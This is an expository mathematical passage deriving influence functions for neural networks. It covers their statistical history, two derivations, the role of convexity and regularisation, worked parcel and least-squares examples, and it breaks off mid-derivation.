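# Deriving influence functions for neural networks from optimal parameters, upweighting and the zero-gradient condition

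## The question, the notation and where the method came from

An influence function is a formula that estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Statisticians developed it in the 1970s and early 1980s to study estimates such as averages and regression lines. Since 2017, machine-learning researchers have also used it to find the training examples that contributed most to a neural network's prediction.

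The question is how a trained model, and a particular prediction, would differ if one example had been absent from the training data. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict which of them would return to hospital within 30 days. They deliberately deleted 20 of the 24 young children from the data. Three of the four remaining children had returned to hospital, and the model made wrong predictions for many children it had not been trained on. Its coefficients did not clearly show the cause, since 14 of the 127 patient features had a larger coefficient than the one marking a child. The influence function did show it, because for one child with a wrong prediction, each of the four training children had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient.

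The direct way to answer the question is leave-one-out retraining: delete the example, train again and compare the two models. Doing this for all n examples takes n further training runs, which Koh and Liang call "prohibitively slow". In one experiment with 55,000 images of handwritten digits, they retrained only for the 500 images that the formula ranked as most influential on one test image. For a small neural network, they cut the data to a tenth and the model to 2,616 parameters because repeated retraining took too much computation. Influence functions avoid this retraining because they use only the original trained model.

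### Parameters, loss and curvature

Suppose three parcels took 1, 2 and 6 days to arrive, and a simple model predicts that every future parcel will take θ days. The number θ is the model's only parameter, meaning the only quantity that training adjusts. In a neural network, θ is a long list of p parameters.

The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the parameters θ fit an example z. For the parcels, half the squared error will do: L(z, θ) = ½(θ − z)². The training objective R(θ) is the average loss over the n training examples,

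R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ),

and training looks for the minimiser θ̂, the parameters at which R is lowest. For the parcels θ̂ is the ordinary mean, 3 days. Many models also carry a penalty on large parameters, known as regularisation, which Koh and Liang fold into L.

The gradient ∇R(θ) is the list of slopes of R, one for each parameter. At the minimiser every slope is zero, because otherwise a small step downhill would lower R. This is the zero-gradient condition, or first-order stationarity. In the parcel model each example contributes a slope of θ − z, and at θ = 3 the three contributions are 2, 1 and −3, which sum to zero. The condition is necessary for a minimum but not sufficient, since the gradient is also zero at maxima and saddle points.

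The Hessian H is the p × p matrix of second derivatives of R at the trained parameters θ̂. It measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. The more steeply R curves, the less a given disturbance shifts the minimiser. In the parcel model, H is the single number 1. A Hessian is positive definite if vᵀHv > 0 for every nonzero v, which means that R curves upward in every direction from θ̂. A positive definite matrix always has an inverse, H⁻¹, which the influence formula uses.

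The derivation also needs assumptions about the overall shape of R. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Every point of zero gradient is then a global minimiser, although a function with a flat bottom has many of them. A strictly convex function, where the line stays above the graph between its ends, has at most one minimiser. Its Hessian may still not be invertible there. For example, θ⁴ is strictly convex, but its second derivative at the minimum is zero, which has no inverse. Koh and Liang assume a positive definite Hessian as well as a strictly convex objective. Both conditions hold if R is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is at least some fixed positive number in every direction and at every θ.

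### A continuous weight in place of a deletion

Deleting an example is a yes-or-no change, and calculus has no purchase on it. Upweighting turns it into a continuous one. Add ε times the loss of one example z to the training objective, and write the new minimiser as a function of ε:

θ̂(ε) = the minimiser of R(θ) + εL(z, θ).

This is the response function. The example had weight 1/n in the original average and now has weight 1/n + ε. At ε = 0 the response function gives back θ̂, and at ε = −1/n the example's weight is zero, which leaves

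R(θ) − (1/n)L(z, θ) = ((n − 1)/n) × (the average loss over the other n − 1 examples).

The factor (n − 1)/n scales the whole objective without changing where its minimum is. So θ̂(−1/n) is the minimiser of the leave-one-out retraining objective, with no approximation so far.

The approximation comes with the next step. A first-order Taylor approximation replaces a curve near a point by its tangent there, f(ε) ≈ f(0) + εf′(0), and for a smooth function the error shrinks roughly with ε². Applied to the response function, it gives

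θ̂(−1/n) − θ̂ ≈ −(1/n) × dθ̂(ε)/dε, with the derivative taken at ε = 0.

One derivative at the existing solution thus replaces a whole training run. For the 6-day parcel, the response function is (3 + 6ε)/(1 + ε), and its slope at zero is 3. Removing the parcel corresponds to ε = −1/3, so the estimated prediction falls by 1 day, to 2 days. The true mean of the other two parcels is 1.5 days. The gap is large because the removed parcel is a third of the data. For a mean of n numbers, the estimated shift is (n − 1)/n of the true shift, so with a thousand parcels the error would be a tenth of one per cent of the true shift.

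### The formula and its signs

For a smooth, strongly convex objective, differentiating the zero-gradient condition gives the derivative in closed form:

dθ̂(ε)/dε at ε = 0 equals −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

This is the influence of z on the parameters. The gradient ∇L(z, θ̂) is the slope of the example's own loss at the trained parameters, and the inverse Hessian converts that slope into a change in the parameters. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as a measure of the "resistance" of the other training points to the removal of z. The minus sign appears because extra weight on an example moves the minimiser in a direction that lowers that example's loss.

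Usually the quantity of interest is a prediction. Let z_test be a test example, one that played no part in training. The chain rule gives the influence of z on its loss:

dL(z_test, θ̂(ε))/dε at ε = 0 equals −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

A negative influence on test loss means that upweighting the example lowers that loss. The example helps with this test case, and removing it should raise the test loss by about 1/n times the size of the influence. A positive influence marks a harmful example. Koh and Liang often plot the influence with its sign reversed, so that helpful examples appear as positive numbers. We can check the sign convention by using an example as its own test case. The formula then gives −gᵀH⁻¹g, where g is the example's gradient. This is never positive when the Hessian H is positive definite, as expected, because giving an example more weight cannot make the model fit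 it worse.

For the parcels, take a new parcel that arrives after 4 days as the test example.

| Training parcel | Slope of its loss at θ̂ = 3 | Influence on θ | Estimated change in θ if removed | True change in θ if removed | Influence on test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2 | −2 | +0.67 | +1 | +2 |
| 2 days | 1 | −1 | +0.33 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 6 days | −3 | +3 | −1 | −1.5 | −3 |

The 6-day parcel is the helpful one because it raises the prediction from 3 towards 4. The influences on θ add up to zero, and so do the influences on test loss. This holds for any model to which the formula applies, because the gradients of the training examples add up to zero at θ̂.

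Two other conventions are common. Some works lower the weight of the example by ε, so that ε = +1/n removes it; replacing ε with −ε converts their formulas to the upweighting form. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (Fisher, Liu and colleagues, 2022) instead multiplies the average loss by 1 − ε and adds ε times the loss of z, which keeps the total weight at one. The derivative at ε = 0 is the same, because the additional term contains ∇R(θ̂), which is zero, but removing an example now requires ε = −1/(n − 1). For the parcels, this scaling happens to give the true answer, −½ × 3 = −1.5. With tens of thousands of examples, the choice between −1/n and −1/(n − 1) makes almost no difference.

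### From the jackknife to neural networks

The formula began as a by-product of work on the jackknife, a procedure for judging how much an estimate would vary from one sample to another. The statistician omits one observation, recomputes the estimate, repeats this for every observation and combines the results into an estimate of variance and a correction for bias. In *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, a Bell Laboratories memorandum, Jaeckel (1972) gave the observation slightly less weight instead of omitting it, and took the limit as the reduction went to zero.

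One of Jaeckel's examples already contains the influence formula for a single parameter. He considered an estimate T that solves Σᵢ wᵢh(Xᵢ, T) = 0, where the wᵢ are weights on the observations Xᵢ, and differentiated the equation with respect to one weight. With all weights equal to 1/n, the result is

−h(Xₖ, T) / [(1/n) Σᵢ h₂(Xᵢ, T)],

where h₂ is the derivative of h with respect to T. If h is the derivative of a loss, the equation is the zero-gradient condition, the numerator is the gradient for observation k and the denominator is the Hessian. Jaeckel had no particular interest in which observation mattered most. He squared these derivatives and averaged them to obtain a variance.

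Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied how robust an estimator is, meaning how far a little contamination in the data could move it. He treated the estimator as a function of the whole distribution of the data and studied its first derivative. The contaminating value can be any value, including one that doesn't occur in the sample. The influence of a value z on the mean is z minus the mean, which grows without limit as z grows, so a single extreme observation can move the mean arbitrarily far.

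Data analysts had a more practical worry, which was whether a few cases had determined the regression they had fitted. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, measured how far the least-squares estimate moves when one observation is deleted, and expressed the distance in terms of the confidence region around the original estimate. He also showed that this distance can be computed from the full fit alone, without running n + 1 separate regressions. In a data set on United States employment from 1947 to 1962, deleting 1951 moved the estimate to the edge of a 35% confidence region, further than deleting any other year. The year with the largest studentised residual (its error divided by the standard error of that error) was 1956, but deleting it moved the estimate much less, so the worst-fitted example need not be the most influential.

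Cook and Weisberg (1980) connected the two lines of work in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*. They used an influence function computed from the sample to assess single cases and groups of cases, with cloud-seeding experiments in Florida as their example. Later authors usually credit the general formula to Cook and Weisberg's 1982 book, *Residuals and Influence in Regression*. Cook (1986) valued Hampel's influence curve for designing robust estimators but thought it might hinder diagnostics, because its definition relies on the true distribution of the data.

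These were methods for small problems. According to Koh and Liang, the 1980 paper worked with 24 observations and 10 parameters, and a computer can easily write out and invert a Hessian of that size. For a network with a million parameters, the Hessian has a trillion entries. Koh and Liang's practical contribution was to avoid forming it by using Hessian-vector products, which multiply H by a vector with about as much computation as a gradient takes. From these they approximated the product with H⁻¹ that the formula requires. They also had a different aim. Jaeckel wanted to estimate a variance and Cook wanted to flag problems in a regression, while Koh and Liang wanted to explain individual predictions of models whose parameters nobody can interpret directly.

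Koh and Liang acknowledged that the formula approximates leave-one-out retraining under the assumptions that the trained parameters minimise the training objective and that this objective is twice differentiable and strictly convex. Neural networks generally meet neither condition. Koh and Liang argued from experiments that the estimates remain useful anyway. However, according to a 2022 paper by Bae and colleagues, quoted in the online explainer *Influence functions*, the estimates for neural networks often match actual retraining poorly.

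## The derivation for a smooth, strongly convex objective

The formula for the influence on the parameters comes from comparing the zero-gradient conditions at θ̂, which minimises the training objective R(θ), and at θ̂(ε), which minimises the upweighted objective R(θ) + εL(z, θ). One standard method expands the condition at θ̂(ε) around θ̂ and discards the small terms, which shows what the formula leaves out. The other first proves that θ̂(ε) is differentiable, then differentiates the condition directly with respect to ε.

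Both assume that the objective R and the loss L(z, θ) have two continuous derivatives in θ, and that θ is unconstrained. They also assume that R is strongly convex, with a curvature of at least μ > 0, so it has exactly one minimiser.

The upweighted objective must also have a unique minimiser. If every example's loss is strongly convex, the objective has one for every ε ≥ −1/n, including ε = −1/n, which removes the example completely. The example's weight is negative when ε is below −1/n. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) point out in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that strongly convex losses then no longer guarantee a strongly convex objective.

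### Expanding the condition around the trained parameters

Koh and Liang give this derivation in an appendix. It begins with the zero-gradient condition at θ̂:

∇R(θ̂) = 0.

The same holds at the minimum of the upweighted objective, whose gradient is the sum of two parts:

∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0.

This second condition determines θ̂(ε), but θ̂(ε) sits inside two gradient functions that usually have no simple inverse. The way round this is to work with the change in the parameters, Δ = θ̂(ε) − θ̂, and to assume that it is small. Since θ̂ does not depend on ε, the derivative of Δ is also the derivative of θ̂(ε). Near θ̂, a first-order Taylor approximation replaces each gradient by a linear function of Δ:

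∇R(θ̂(ε)) ≈ ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ

∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) ≈ ∇L(z, θ̂) + ∇²L(z, θ̂)Δ.

The Hessian H appears because it is the derivative of ∇R at θ̂, and ∇²L(z, θ̂) is the matrix of second derivatives of the single example's loss. Substituting both lines into the second condition gives

0 ≈ ∇R(θ̂) + ε∇L(z, θ̂) + [H + ε∇²L(z, θ̂)]Δ.

The first term is zero, because θ̂ minimises R. This is the step that requires the original parameters to be an optimum. What remains is a system of p linear equations for the p entries of Δ. Strong convexity makes every eigenvalue of H at least μ, so adding a small multiple of another matrix cannot bring any of them down to zero. For small ε the matrix in brackets therefore has an inverse, and

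Δ ≈ −ε[H + ε∇²L(z, θ̂)]⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

The inverse in this expression differs from H⁻¹ by terms of order ε. The factor ε in front turns those terms into terms of order ε², and dropping them leaves

Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

Dividing by ε and letting ε go to zero gives the influence on the parameters, −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

The expression before the last simplification is a Newton step, the move from θ̂ to the minimum of a quadratic approximation of the upweighted objective. If every loss is quadratic, as in the parcel model, the approximation is exact and the step reaches the true minimiser. Koh and Liang describe the influence formula as "in essence" a single Newton step, though it is slightly simpler because it uses only the curvature of R and ignores how the example's new weight changes the curvature. For the 6-day parcel, that omission accounts for the whole difference between the estimated change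 of −1 day and the true change of −1.5 days.

### Why the change is of order ε

Koh and Liang call their derivation "not fully rigorous". It assumes that θ̂(ε) approaches θ̂ as ε shrinks. It also drops terms that are small compared with Δ, which is justified only if Δ is no larger than order ε. If Δ shrank like the square root of ε, a dropped term of size Δ² would be of the same order as the retained term ε∇L(z, θ̂).

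Strong convexity rules this out. Subtract the condition at θ̂ from the condition at θ̂(ε):

∇R(θ̂(ε)) − ∇R(θ̂) = −ε∇L(z, θ̂(ε)).

For a strongly convex function, the gradient must change by a minimum amount between any two points. In symbols, the inner product of the left-hand side with Δ is at least μ‖Δ‖², where ‖Δ‖ is the length of Δ. The inner product of the right-hand side with Δ is at most |ε|·‖∇L(z, θ̂(ε))‖·‖Δ‖, because an inner product never exceeds the product of the two lengths. Putting the two together and dividing by ‖Δ‖ gives

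‖Δ‖ ≤ |ε|·‖∇L(z, θ̂(ε))‖ / μ.

The bound means that an example can move the minimiser far only if its own loss is steep or the objective is nearly flat.

One loose end is that the right-hand side contains θ̂(ε), which is the unknown. Suppose that the curvature of the example's loss never exceeds M in size. Its gradient at θ̂(ε) can then be at most M‖Δ‖ longer than its gradient at θ̂, and rearranging gives

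‖Δ‖ ≤ |ε|·‖∇L(z, θ̂)‖ / (μ − |ε|M), as long as |ε|M < μ.

Every term on the right-hand side now comes from the original model, and Δ goes to zero at least as fast as ε. For the 6-day parcel, μ and M are both 1, the gradient has size 3 and |ε| is 1/3, so the bound is 1.5 days, which equals the true change.

### How large the remaining error is

The size of the error depends on how smooth R is. With two continuous derivatives, the Taylor approximation of ∇R has an error that is small compared with ‖Δ‖, and therefore small compared with ε. So

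θ̂(ε) = θ̂ − εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂) + o(ε),

where o(ε) stands for an error that still goes to zero after division by ε. That is enough to establish the derivative, but the error may shrink only slightly faster than ε. For example, take R(θ) = θ²/2 + (2/5)|θ|^(5/2) and L = −θ. The second derivative of R is 1 + (3/2)|θ|^(1/2), which is continuous and never below 1, while the third derivative is infinite at zero. The formula estimates a shift of ε. For positive ε the true shift solves θ + θ^(3/2) = ε, so it is about ε − ε^(3/2). At ε = 0.01 the error is about 0.0009, roughly nine times ε².

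If R has three continuous derivatives, the error is at most a constant times ε². Carrying the expansion one order further shows where it comes from. Write Δ₁ for the influence −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂). The next term in θ̂(ε) is then

−ε²H⁻¹{∇²L(z, θ̂)Δ₁ + ½∇³R(θ̂)[Δ₁, Δ₁]},

where ∇³R(θ̂)[Δ₁, Δ₁] is the vector obtained by applying the third derivatives of R to Δ₁ twice. The first part arises because reweighting the example changes the curvature of the objective. The second arises because the curvature of R itself varies as the parameters move, and it vanishes when the loss is quadratic.

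Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, work out the corresponding term for a group of m examples. In their version the other examples lose as much weight as the group gains, which keeps the total constant. They then treat the third derivatives as negligible. Apart from its sign, the correction for removing the group is

m/(n − m) × (I − H⁻¹H_S) × the first-order shift,

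where I is the identity matrix and H_S is the average Hessian of the losses in the group. The correction is small if the group is a small part of the data, or if its curvature resembles that of the data as a whole. All the parcels have the same curvature, so for them it is zero. This is why the scaling with constant total weight gave the exact answer in the parcel example.

Removing one example corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the estimated shift is of order 1/n and the error is of order 1/n². These rates require μ to stay bounded away from zero, and the gradients and higher derivatives to stay bounded, as n grows. Even with a large n, the estimate can be inaccurate for an example with a very large gradient or in a direction where the objective is almost flat.

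### Differentiating the condition with the implicit function theorem

Bae and colleagues avoid the approximations by starting from the implicit function theorem, which concerns equations that depend on an adjustable number ε. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues state the theorem in full in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025). Suppose p such equations in p unknowns are continuously differentiable and have a solution at ε = 0. Suppose also that the p × p matrix of their derivatives with respect to the unknowns is invertible at that solution. Then for every ε close enough to zero, there is exactly one solution near the original one, and it is a continuously differentiable function of ε.

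The idea behind the theorem is that smooth equations are almost linear near a known solution. A linear system with an invertible matrix has one solution, and that solution moves smoothly as the system changes.

Here the equations are the zero-gradient condition,

∇R(θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0,

with one equation for each parameter. At ε = 0 they have the solution θ̂. Their derivatives with respect to θ form the matrix ∇²R(θ) + ε∇²L(z, θ), which at ε = 0 and θ = θ̂ is the Hessian H. Strong convexity makes H invertible, so the theorem applies and yields a differentiable function. This function is the response function θ̂(ε), because a strongly convex objective has only one point of zero gradient.

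The equation

∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0

therefore holds for every ε in the range. Its left-hand side is always zero, so its derivative with respect to ε is zero as well. The chain rule handles the dependence through θ̂(ε), and the product rule adds a term for the factor ε:

[∇²R(θ̂(ε)) + ε∇²L(z, θ̂(ε))] × dθ̂(ε)/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0.

At ε = 0, the term with ε∇²L disappears and θ̂(ε) becomes θ̂, which leaves

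H × dθ̂(ε)/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0.

Multiplying by H⁻¹ gives −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂) again, this time without dropping any terms. Bae and colleagues get the same expression with a plus sign because they downweight the example.

The differentiated equation also gives the slope of the response function at every other ε in the range, and integrating the slope from 0 to −1/n would give the exact leave-one-out change. The influence estimate instead uses the slope at zero for the whole interval. For the 6-day parcel, the slope is 3/(1 + ε)², which rises from 3 at ε = 0 to 6.75 at complete removal.

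On its own, the theorem guarantees a derivative at zero, but not that the curve of solutions extends to −1/n, where the training point is fully removed. If every loss is strongly convex, the curve does extend that far, because the Hessian of the objective stays invertible from zero to −1/n.

### Which line needs which assumption

The table sets each assumption against the steps that depend on it.

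| Assumption | Step in the expansion | Step with the implicit function theorem | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ̂ and θ̂(ε) are minimisers at their respective weights | Writing down the two conditions | Identifying the curve of solutions with the retrained parameters | The formula may follow a saddle point or a maximum |
| The gradient is zero at both | Cancelling ∇R(θ̂) and setting the expansion to zero | Starting the curve at θ̂ and setting the derivative of the condition to zero | A term −H⁻¹∇R(θ̂) remains, which does not shrink with ε |
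| R and L have two continuous derivatives | Replacing each gradient by a linear function | Meeting the theorem's smoothness condition | The Hessian may jump or fail to exist |
| H is invertible | Solving for Δ | Applying the theorem and solving for the derivative | The linear equations have no solution or infinitely many |
| ε is small | Dropping ε∇²L(z, θ̂) and the Taylor errors | Staying within the theorem's range and using the slope at zero | The estimate departs from the true change |

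When R is smooth and the parameters are unconstrained, the gradient of R is zero at any minimiser. If a constraint stops θ from moving further downhill, the gradient at the minimum can be non-zero, and the cancellation then fails. Stopping training early also leaves a non-zero gradient, but then the parameters are not a minimiser.

### Strict convexity is not enough

Authors state the assumption about H most loosely. In their appendix, Koh and Liang write that R is strictly convex, by which they mean that its Hessian exists and is positive definite. Mlodozeniec and colleagues list only strict convexity in a lemma, though they require an invertible Hessian in the text before it. The influence formula can fail under strict convexity alone, because a strictly convex function such as θ⁴ can have a Hessian with no inverse.

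Take a single parameter with R(θ) = θ⁴/4 and L = aθ, where a is any number other than zero. R is strictly convex and has its only minimum at θ̂ = 0. The zero-gradient condition for the upweighted objective is θ³ + εa = 0, so

θ̂(ε) = −(εa)^(1/3).

Every ε has exactly one minimiser, which moves continuously as ε changes. But its derivative grows without limit as ε approaches zero, because the cube root has a vertical tangent there. With a = 1, a weight of ε = −0.001 moves the minimiser by 0.1, a hundred times the size of ε. A weight of one millionth moves it by 0.01, ten thousand times the size of ε.

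Each derivation fails here because the Hessian at θ̂ is 3θ̂² = 0. The Taylor expansion drops θ³, the only term that could balance εa, and so reduces to 0 ≈ εa, which is false. The implicit function theorem does not apply because the derivative of θ³ at zero is zero, and the bound on Δ is unavailable because no μ > 0 exists.

The same thing can happen with real training examples. If two examples have losses θ⁴/4 + aθ and θ⁴/4 − aθ, their average is θ⁴/4. Each loss has a non-zero gradient at the average's minimum, and upweighting either example moves the minimiser at an infinite initial rate.

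### A local minimum is enough

The derivation doesn't need strong convexity, which constrains R at every θ, because the formula uses only the gradient and the Hessian at θ̂. It is enough for θ̂ to be a strict local minimum, meaning that R is higher at every other point nearby, and for the Hessian of R there to be positive definite. Mlodozeniec and colleagues call the belief that influence functions work only for convex losses a "prevalent misconception".

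A positive definite Hessian is invertible, so the implicit function theorem gives a smooth curve of zero-gradient points through θ̂. For small ε, these points are strict local minima rather than saddle points or maxima, because the second derivatives are continuous and so the Hessian of the upweighted objective stays positive definite along the curve. The curve therefore tracks the local minimum that training found as ε changes, and its initial direction is −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

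A strict minimum does not guarantee the condition on the Hessian, since θ⁴ has a strict minimum at zero but its second derivative there is zero. An invertible Hessian at a local minimum must be positive definite, because a local minimum has no direction of negative curvature. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) state something close to this weaker requirement in *Under the Influence*, where they say that the formula is well defined for a positive definite Hessian at a true minimum of the loss, and that neural networks usually violate these assumptions.

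Giving up convexity changes what the estimate means. For example, R(θ) = (θ² − 1)²/4 has two equally deep minima, at −1 and 1, with a curvature of 2 at each. If training ended at θ̂ = 1 and we add εθ to the objective, the formula gives a slope of −1/2, and the minimum near 1 does move to about 1 − ε/2. But for any positive ε, however small, the minimum near −1 is now deeper, so the global minimiser is close to −1.

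The formula correctly predicts the nearby minimum but gives no information about the jump. Gradient descent restarted from θ̂ with a small ε would find the nearby minimum, whereas a run from another starting point might end in the other valley. Once ε exceeds about 0.385, the right-hand valley disappears and there is no nearby minimum to follow. A separate problem arises if the minima form a flat valley floor, as they often do in large networks. H then has no inverse, and practitioners usually add damping.

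### From parameters to a test loss

The chain rule carries the result over to the loss on a test example:

dL(z_test, θ̂(ε))/dε = ∇L(z_test, θ̂(ε))ᵀ × dθ̂(ε)/dε.

At ε = 0 this becomes the influence on test loss,

−∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The same step works for a predicted probability or any other differentiable output, with its gradient in place of ∇L(z_test, θ̂). It does not work for a count of correct answers, because the count stays constant under most small changes to the parameters and jumps under others.

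Sindlinger and colleagues write the formula without the minus sign because they report the effect of removing the example, so their positive scores mark helpful examples.

Because H is symmetric, its inverse can be applied to either gradient, and the choice affects the amount of computation. Koh and Liang calculate H⁻¹∇L(z_test, θ̂) once for each test example, and then need only an inner product with the gradient of each training example. Applying the inverse to the training gradients instead would require solving a linear system for every training example.

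The chain rule introduces a second linear approximation, because it approximates the test loss by its tangent. Suppose a new parcel takes exactly 3 days, as the model predicts. The gradient of its loss is then zero, and so is the influence of every training parcel on it. Removing the 6-day parcel would still lower the prediction to 1.5 days and raise the loss from 0 to 1.125. Zero influence on a perfectly fitted test case therefore means only that the first-order effect is zero, and removing a training example may still change the loss.

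### Replacing one example by another

Both derivations work for any smooth added term, not only the loss of a training example. If we add εQ(θ) to the objective, the same steps give −H⁻¹∇Q(θ̂) as the derivative of the optimal parameters with respect to ε at ε = 0. If Q is the total loss of a group of examples, the group's influence is the sum of the individual influences. Interactions between its members appear only at order ε² and above.

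To replace an example z by a changed version z′, Koh and Liang move weight from one to the other:

R(θ) + εL(z′, θ) − εL(z, θ).

At ε = 1/n the original has lost all its weight and the changed version has the full weight of a training example. The function Q is now the difference between the two losses, so the derivative at ε = 0 is

−H⁻¹[∇L(z′, θ̂) − ∇L(z, θ̂)],

and the estimated effect of the replacement is 1/n times this vector. The sign of that factor deserves care. Removal corresponds to ε = −1/n but replacement to ε = +1/n, and the line after this formula in the paper prints −1/n by mistake.

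We can check this by replacing the 6-day parcel with a 3-day parcel. The two gradients at θ̂ = 3 are −3 and 0, so the estimated change is −(1/3) × 3 = −1 day, which matches the new mean of 2 days for parcels that take 1, 2 and 3 days. The estimate is exact because the two losses have the same curvature, so moving weight between them doesn't change the objective's curvature.

The change from z to z′ need not be small. Only the weight varies continuously, so z′ can have a different label or a different word in a sentence. If the input x consists of continuous numbers and changes by a small amount δ, a further Taylor approximation simplifies the difference between the gradients:

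∇L(z′, θ̂) − ∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ [∇ₓ∇L(z, θ̂)]δ,

where ∇ₓ∇L is the matrix that records how each parameter's slope changes with each input number. The estimated change in the test loss is then

−(1/n)∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ [∇ₓ∇L(z, θ̂)]δ.

This expression shows which small change to a training input would raise a given test loss fastest. Koh and Liang used it to attack a classifier that distinguishes dogs from fish. They trained only the top layer of an existing image network. This amounts to logistic regression on fixed features, so it is much closer to the convex setting than training the whole network.

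For 335 (57%) of the 591 test images that the model classified correctly, changing one of the 1,800 training images in a way invisible to a viewer reversed the prediction. Changing ten training images per test image reversed all but one of the 591 predictions. The model was retrained after every change, so these figures do not depend on the accuracy of the estimate.

### Where to put the regulariser

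With the regularisation penalty P(θ) written separately from each example's data loss ℓ(z, θ), the training objective is

R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(zᵢ, θ) + P(θ).

Like Koh and Liang, Bae and colleagues fold the penalty into each example's loss, so that L = ℓ + P. The average of these losses is still R, so θ̂ and H do not change. In either case, H must include the penalty's second derivatives. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that papers often do not mention this, and that without these derivatives the Hessian may have negative eigenvalues even after training has converged. The penalty can also make R strongly convex. If the data losses are merely convex and P(θ) = (c/2)‖θ‖² for some c > 0, then the curvature of R is at least c.

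The difference lies in what happens when the weight of an example changes. If the penalty is part of its loss, upweighting the example also strengthens the penalty:

folded in: −H⁻¹[∇ℓ(z, θ̂) + ∇P(θ̂)]

kept apart: −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ̂).

These correspond to two ways of retraining without the example. Folding the penalty in is equivalent to minimising the average loss over the remaining n − 1 examples plus the same P. Keeping it separate makes the penalty n/(n − 1) times as strong relative to the average loss, as happens when the objective is a sum of losses and the penalty's coefficient stays fixed after the example is removed.

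For the parcels, let P(θ) = ½θ². The penalty lowers the prediction from 3 days to 1.5, and H becomes 2. The table shows the change in the prediction after each removal.

| Parcel removed | Folded in: estimate | Folded in: retrained | Kept apart: estimate | Kept apart: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | +0.33 | +0.5 | +0.08 | +0.1 |
| 2 days | +0.17 | +0.25 | −0.08 | −0.1 |
| 6 days | −0.5 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.9 |

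The effect of removing the 2-day parcel changes sign depending on how the penalty is handled. If the penalty is included in each parcel's loss, the prediction rises because the other two parcels have a higher mean. If the penalty is a separate term, it stays at full strength while there is one fewer parcel to offset it, so the prediction falls. In both cases, the estimate has the same sign as the change from retraining with the penalty handled the same way.

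The two estimates differ by 0.25 for every parcel, and in general by H⁻¹∇P(θ̂)/n. This difference is the same for every example, so the ranking from most helpful to most harmful for a given test loss stays the same. A ranking by absolute size can change, and so can the sign of an individual influence. The influences add up to zero only when each example's loss includes the penalty, because the gradients of the data losses alone add up to −n∇P(θ̂).

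The test loss should normally be the data loss ℓ(z_test, θ) alone, even if the training losses include the penalty. Otherwise the result combines the change in prediction error with the change in the size of the parameters, which can alter the ranking of the training examples.

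## Least squares, where the exact answer is known

In least-squares regression, a closed-form formula gives the exact effect of deleting an example, so we can check the influence estimate against it without retraining. The parcel model was a special case in which every example had the same input, so every estimate was too small by the same factor. When the inputs differ, the factor varies between examples, and the estimates can rank the examples incorrectly.

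### Three examples and one parameter

Take the model y = θx, which predicts a label y from an input x, with loss ½(y − θx)². The training data are three pairs (x, y): (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 6). The derivative of an example's loss is −x(y − θx), so the zero-gradient condition is

(1/3)[−(1 − θ) − (2 − θ) − 2(6 − 2θ)] = 2θ − 5 = 0.

The solution is θ̂ = 2.5, and the Hessian, the derivative of 2θ − 5, is H = 2. Upweighting the example (2, 6) by ε adds ε(4θ − 12) to the gradient. The new condition is (2 + 4ε)θ = 5 + 12ε, so the response function is

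θ̂(ε) = (5 + 12ε)/(2 + 4ε).

The response function's slope is 1/(1 + 2ε)², which equals 1 at ε = 0. The influence formula also gives 1, because the example's gradient at θ̂ is −2 and −(−2)/2 = 1. Removing the example means setting ε = −1/3, so the estimated change in θ is −1/3. The exact change is −1, since θ̂(−1/3) = 1.5, so the estimate has the right sign but a third of the right size.

| Example removed | Residual (label minus prediction) | Estimated change in θ | True change in θ | True change divided by estimate |
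|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −1.5 | +0.25 | +0.30 | 1.2 |
| (1, 2) | −0.5 | +0.083 | +0.10 | 1.2 |
| (2, 6) | +1 | −0.33 | −1 | 3 |

The last column depends only on the inputs. The examples (1, 1) and (1, 2) have different labels and residuals but the same input, and their estimates are off by the same factor.

### The exact deletion formula

Now let the input x be a list of p numbers and the prediction xᵀθ. Write r = y − xᵀθ̂ for the residual of the example whose weight changes. The gradient of its loss at θ̂ is −rx, and the second derivatives of its loss form the matrix xxᵀ. The Hessian H is the average of these matrices over the training data. If b is the average of xy over the same data, the two zero-gradient conditions are

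Hθ̂ = b

(H + εxxᵀ)θ̂(ε) = b + εxy.

Subtract (H + εxxᵀ)θ̂ from both sides of the second equation, and use the first to replace Hθ̂ by b. With Δ = θ̂(ε) − θ̂ as before, the result is

(H + εxxᵀ)Δ = εrx.

This equation is exact, because the gradients were already linear in θ and needed no Taylor approximation. It remains to invert the matrix on the left. The matrix xxᵀ has rank one, meaning that it turns every vector into a multiple of x. For such a change the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse in terms of the old one:

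(H + εxxᵀ)⁻¹ = H⁻¹ − εH⁻¹xxᵀH⁻¹ / (1 + εxᵀH⁻¹x).

We need only its effect on x, which we can check directly:

(H + εxxᵀ)H⁻¹x = x + εx(xᵀH⁻¹x) = (1 + εxᵀH⁻¹x)x.

So Δ = εrH⁻¹x / (1 + εxᵀH⁻¹x). Now set ε = −1/n and define the example's leverage as h = xᵀH⁻¹x/n. The change on removal is

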